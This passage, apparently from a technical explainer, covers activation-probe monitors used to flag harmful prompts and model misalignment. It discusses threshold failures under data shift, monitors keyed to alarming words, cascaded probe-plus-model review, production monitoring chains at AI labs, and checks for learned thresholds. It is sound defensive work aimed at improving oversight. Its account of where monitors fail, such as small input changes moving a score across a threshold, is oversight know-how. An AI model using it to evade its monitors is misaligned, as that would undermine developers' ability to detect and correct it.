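Judging by the available numbers, shifts in the data seem to matter more than these biases. In the worked example, a kernel window of 0.4 raised misses by 0.6 percentage points, and an encoder error as large as 30 degrees raised them by 9 points at 1% false alarms. Moving from short to long prompts raised the misses of Kramár and colleagues' mean probe by 85 points. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the first two figures come from idealised scores and the third from a real monitor.

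A threshold can fail on new data even when the probe still ranks cases fairly well. Tsatsos trained probes on prompts that pair harmless requests with harmful ones using the same alarming words, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts from another benchmark that sound harmful but are benign. They beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC on the training benchmark but by 0.03 to 0.20 on the new prompts, so part of what they detected was alarming language.

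McKenzie and colleagues found a similar weakness with handwritten tests. Their probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency". Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probes' average AUC. Retraining on such examples can change the direction the probe uses as well as its threshold, so it can fix errors that changing the threshold alone cannot.

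### How developers use them

A probe that catches 43% of harmful cases at a 1% false-alarm rate is too weak to block users' requests on its own, but it can select cases for closer review. At a 20% false-alarm rate, the probe in the worked example would catch 88% of harmful cases. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The probe classifies cases below the lower threshold and above the upper one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies those in between. Sending 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than using either one alone.

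OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews cases, an investigative agent, further automated investigation and a human response.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text, but judges these tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This judgement doesn't measure the effect of biased threshold gradients, because the tools are neither simple probes nor JumpReLU latents. Anthropic's interpretability team wants better internal monitors because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less text to monitor. The AI Security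 Institute, the British government's AI testing body, also warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring methods are poorly understood.

### Checks for a monitor with learned thresholds

A team that builds a monitor on learned thresholds or gates can test how much the estimator matters:

1. Compare the estimated slope with a finite difference. Move one threshold slightly up and slightly down, measure the average loss on the same held-out examples each time, and divide the difference by the distance between the two settings.
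2. Log the pre-activations near each threshold that the monitor depends on, separately for harmful and harmless examples.
3. Retrain with other random seeds and bandwidths, then compare the miss rates at the same false-alarm rate.
4. Train a plain probe on the same examples, and combine its token scores in the same way.

In the worked example with equal weights, the loss is 0.365 at an alarm level of 1.45 and 0.387 at 1.55, so the finite-difference slope is about 0.22. A kernel estimate should come close to this, while the deterministic straight-through rule gives 0. The two levels must be far enough apart that many examples score between them. With 1,000 examples of each kind, about 48 do, and the measured slope has a standard error of about 0.07. With 100 of each, the standard error would be as large as the slope. A zero gradient at a threshold is not evidence of robustness, because a small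 change to an input can still move its score across the threshold.

For an autoencoder, the kernel estimates must be averaged over many batches before the comparison, or their noise will look like bias. Running the same test on the encoder's weights can reveal the missing gradient from examples that cross the threshold, which testing the thresholds alone would not detect.

The team can use the log to check whether a threshold is discarding useful signals. If many harmful examples and few harmless ones fall just below the threshold, the team should try the pre-activation as the probe's input. If hardly any examples fall inside the kernel window, the threshold's gradient was probably noisy, and the threshold may need a wider window or more training.

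Training with different seeds shows how much the monitor varies by chance. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design with 100 seeds. Choosing the seed with the lowest validation loss instead of the median seed lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, while the best design had a test error 3.9 points lower than the mean linear probe. A change in bandwidth matters only if its effect exceeds the variation between seeds. The team should measure that effect on the longest and least familiar texts it expects the monitor to process.
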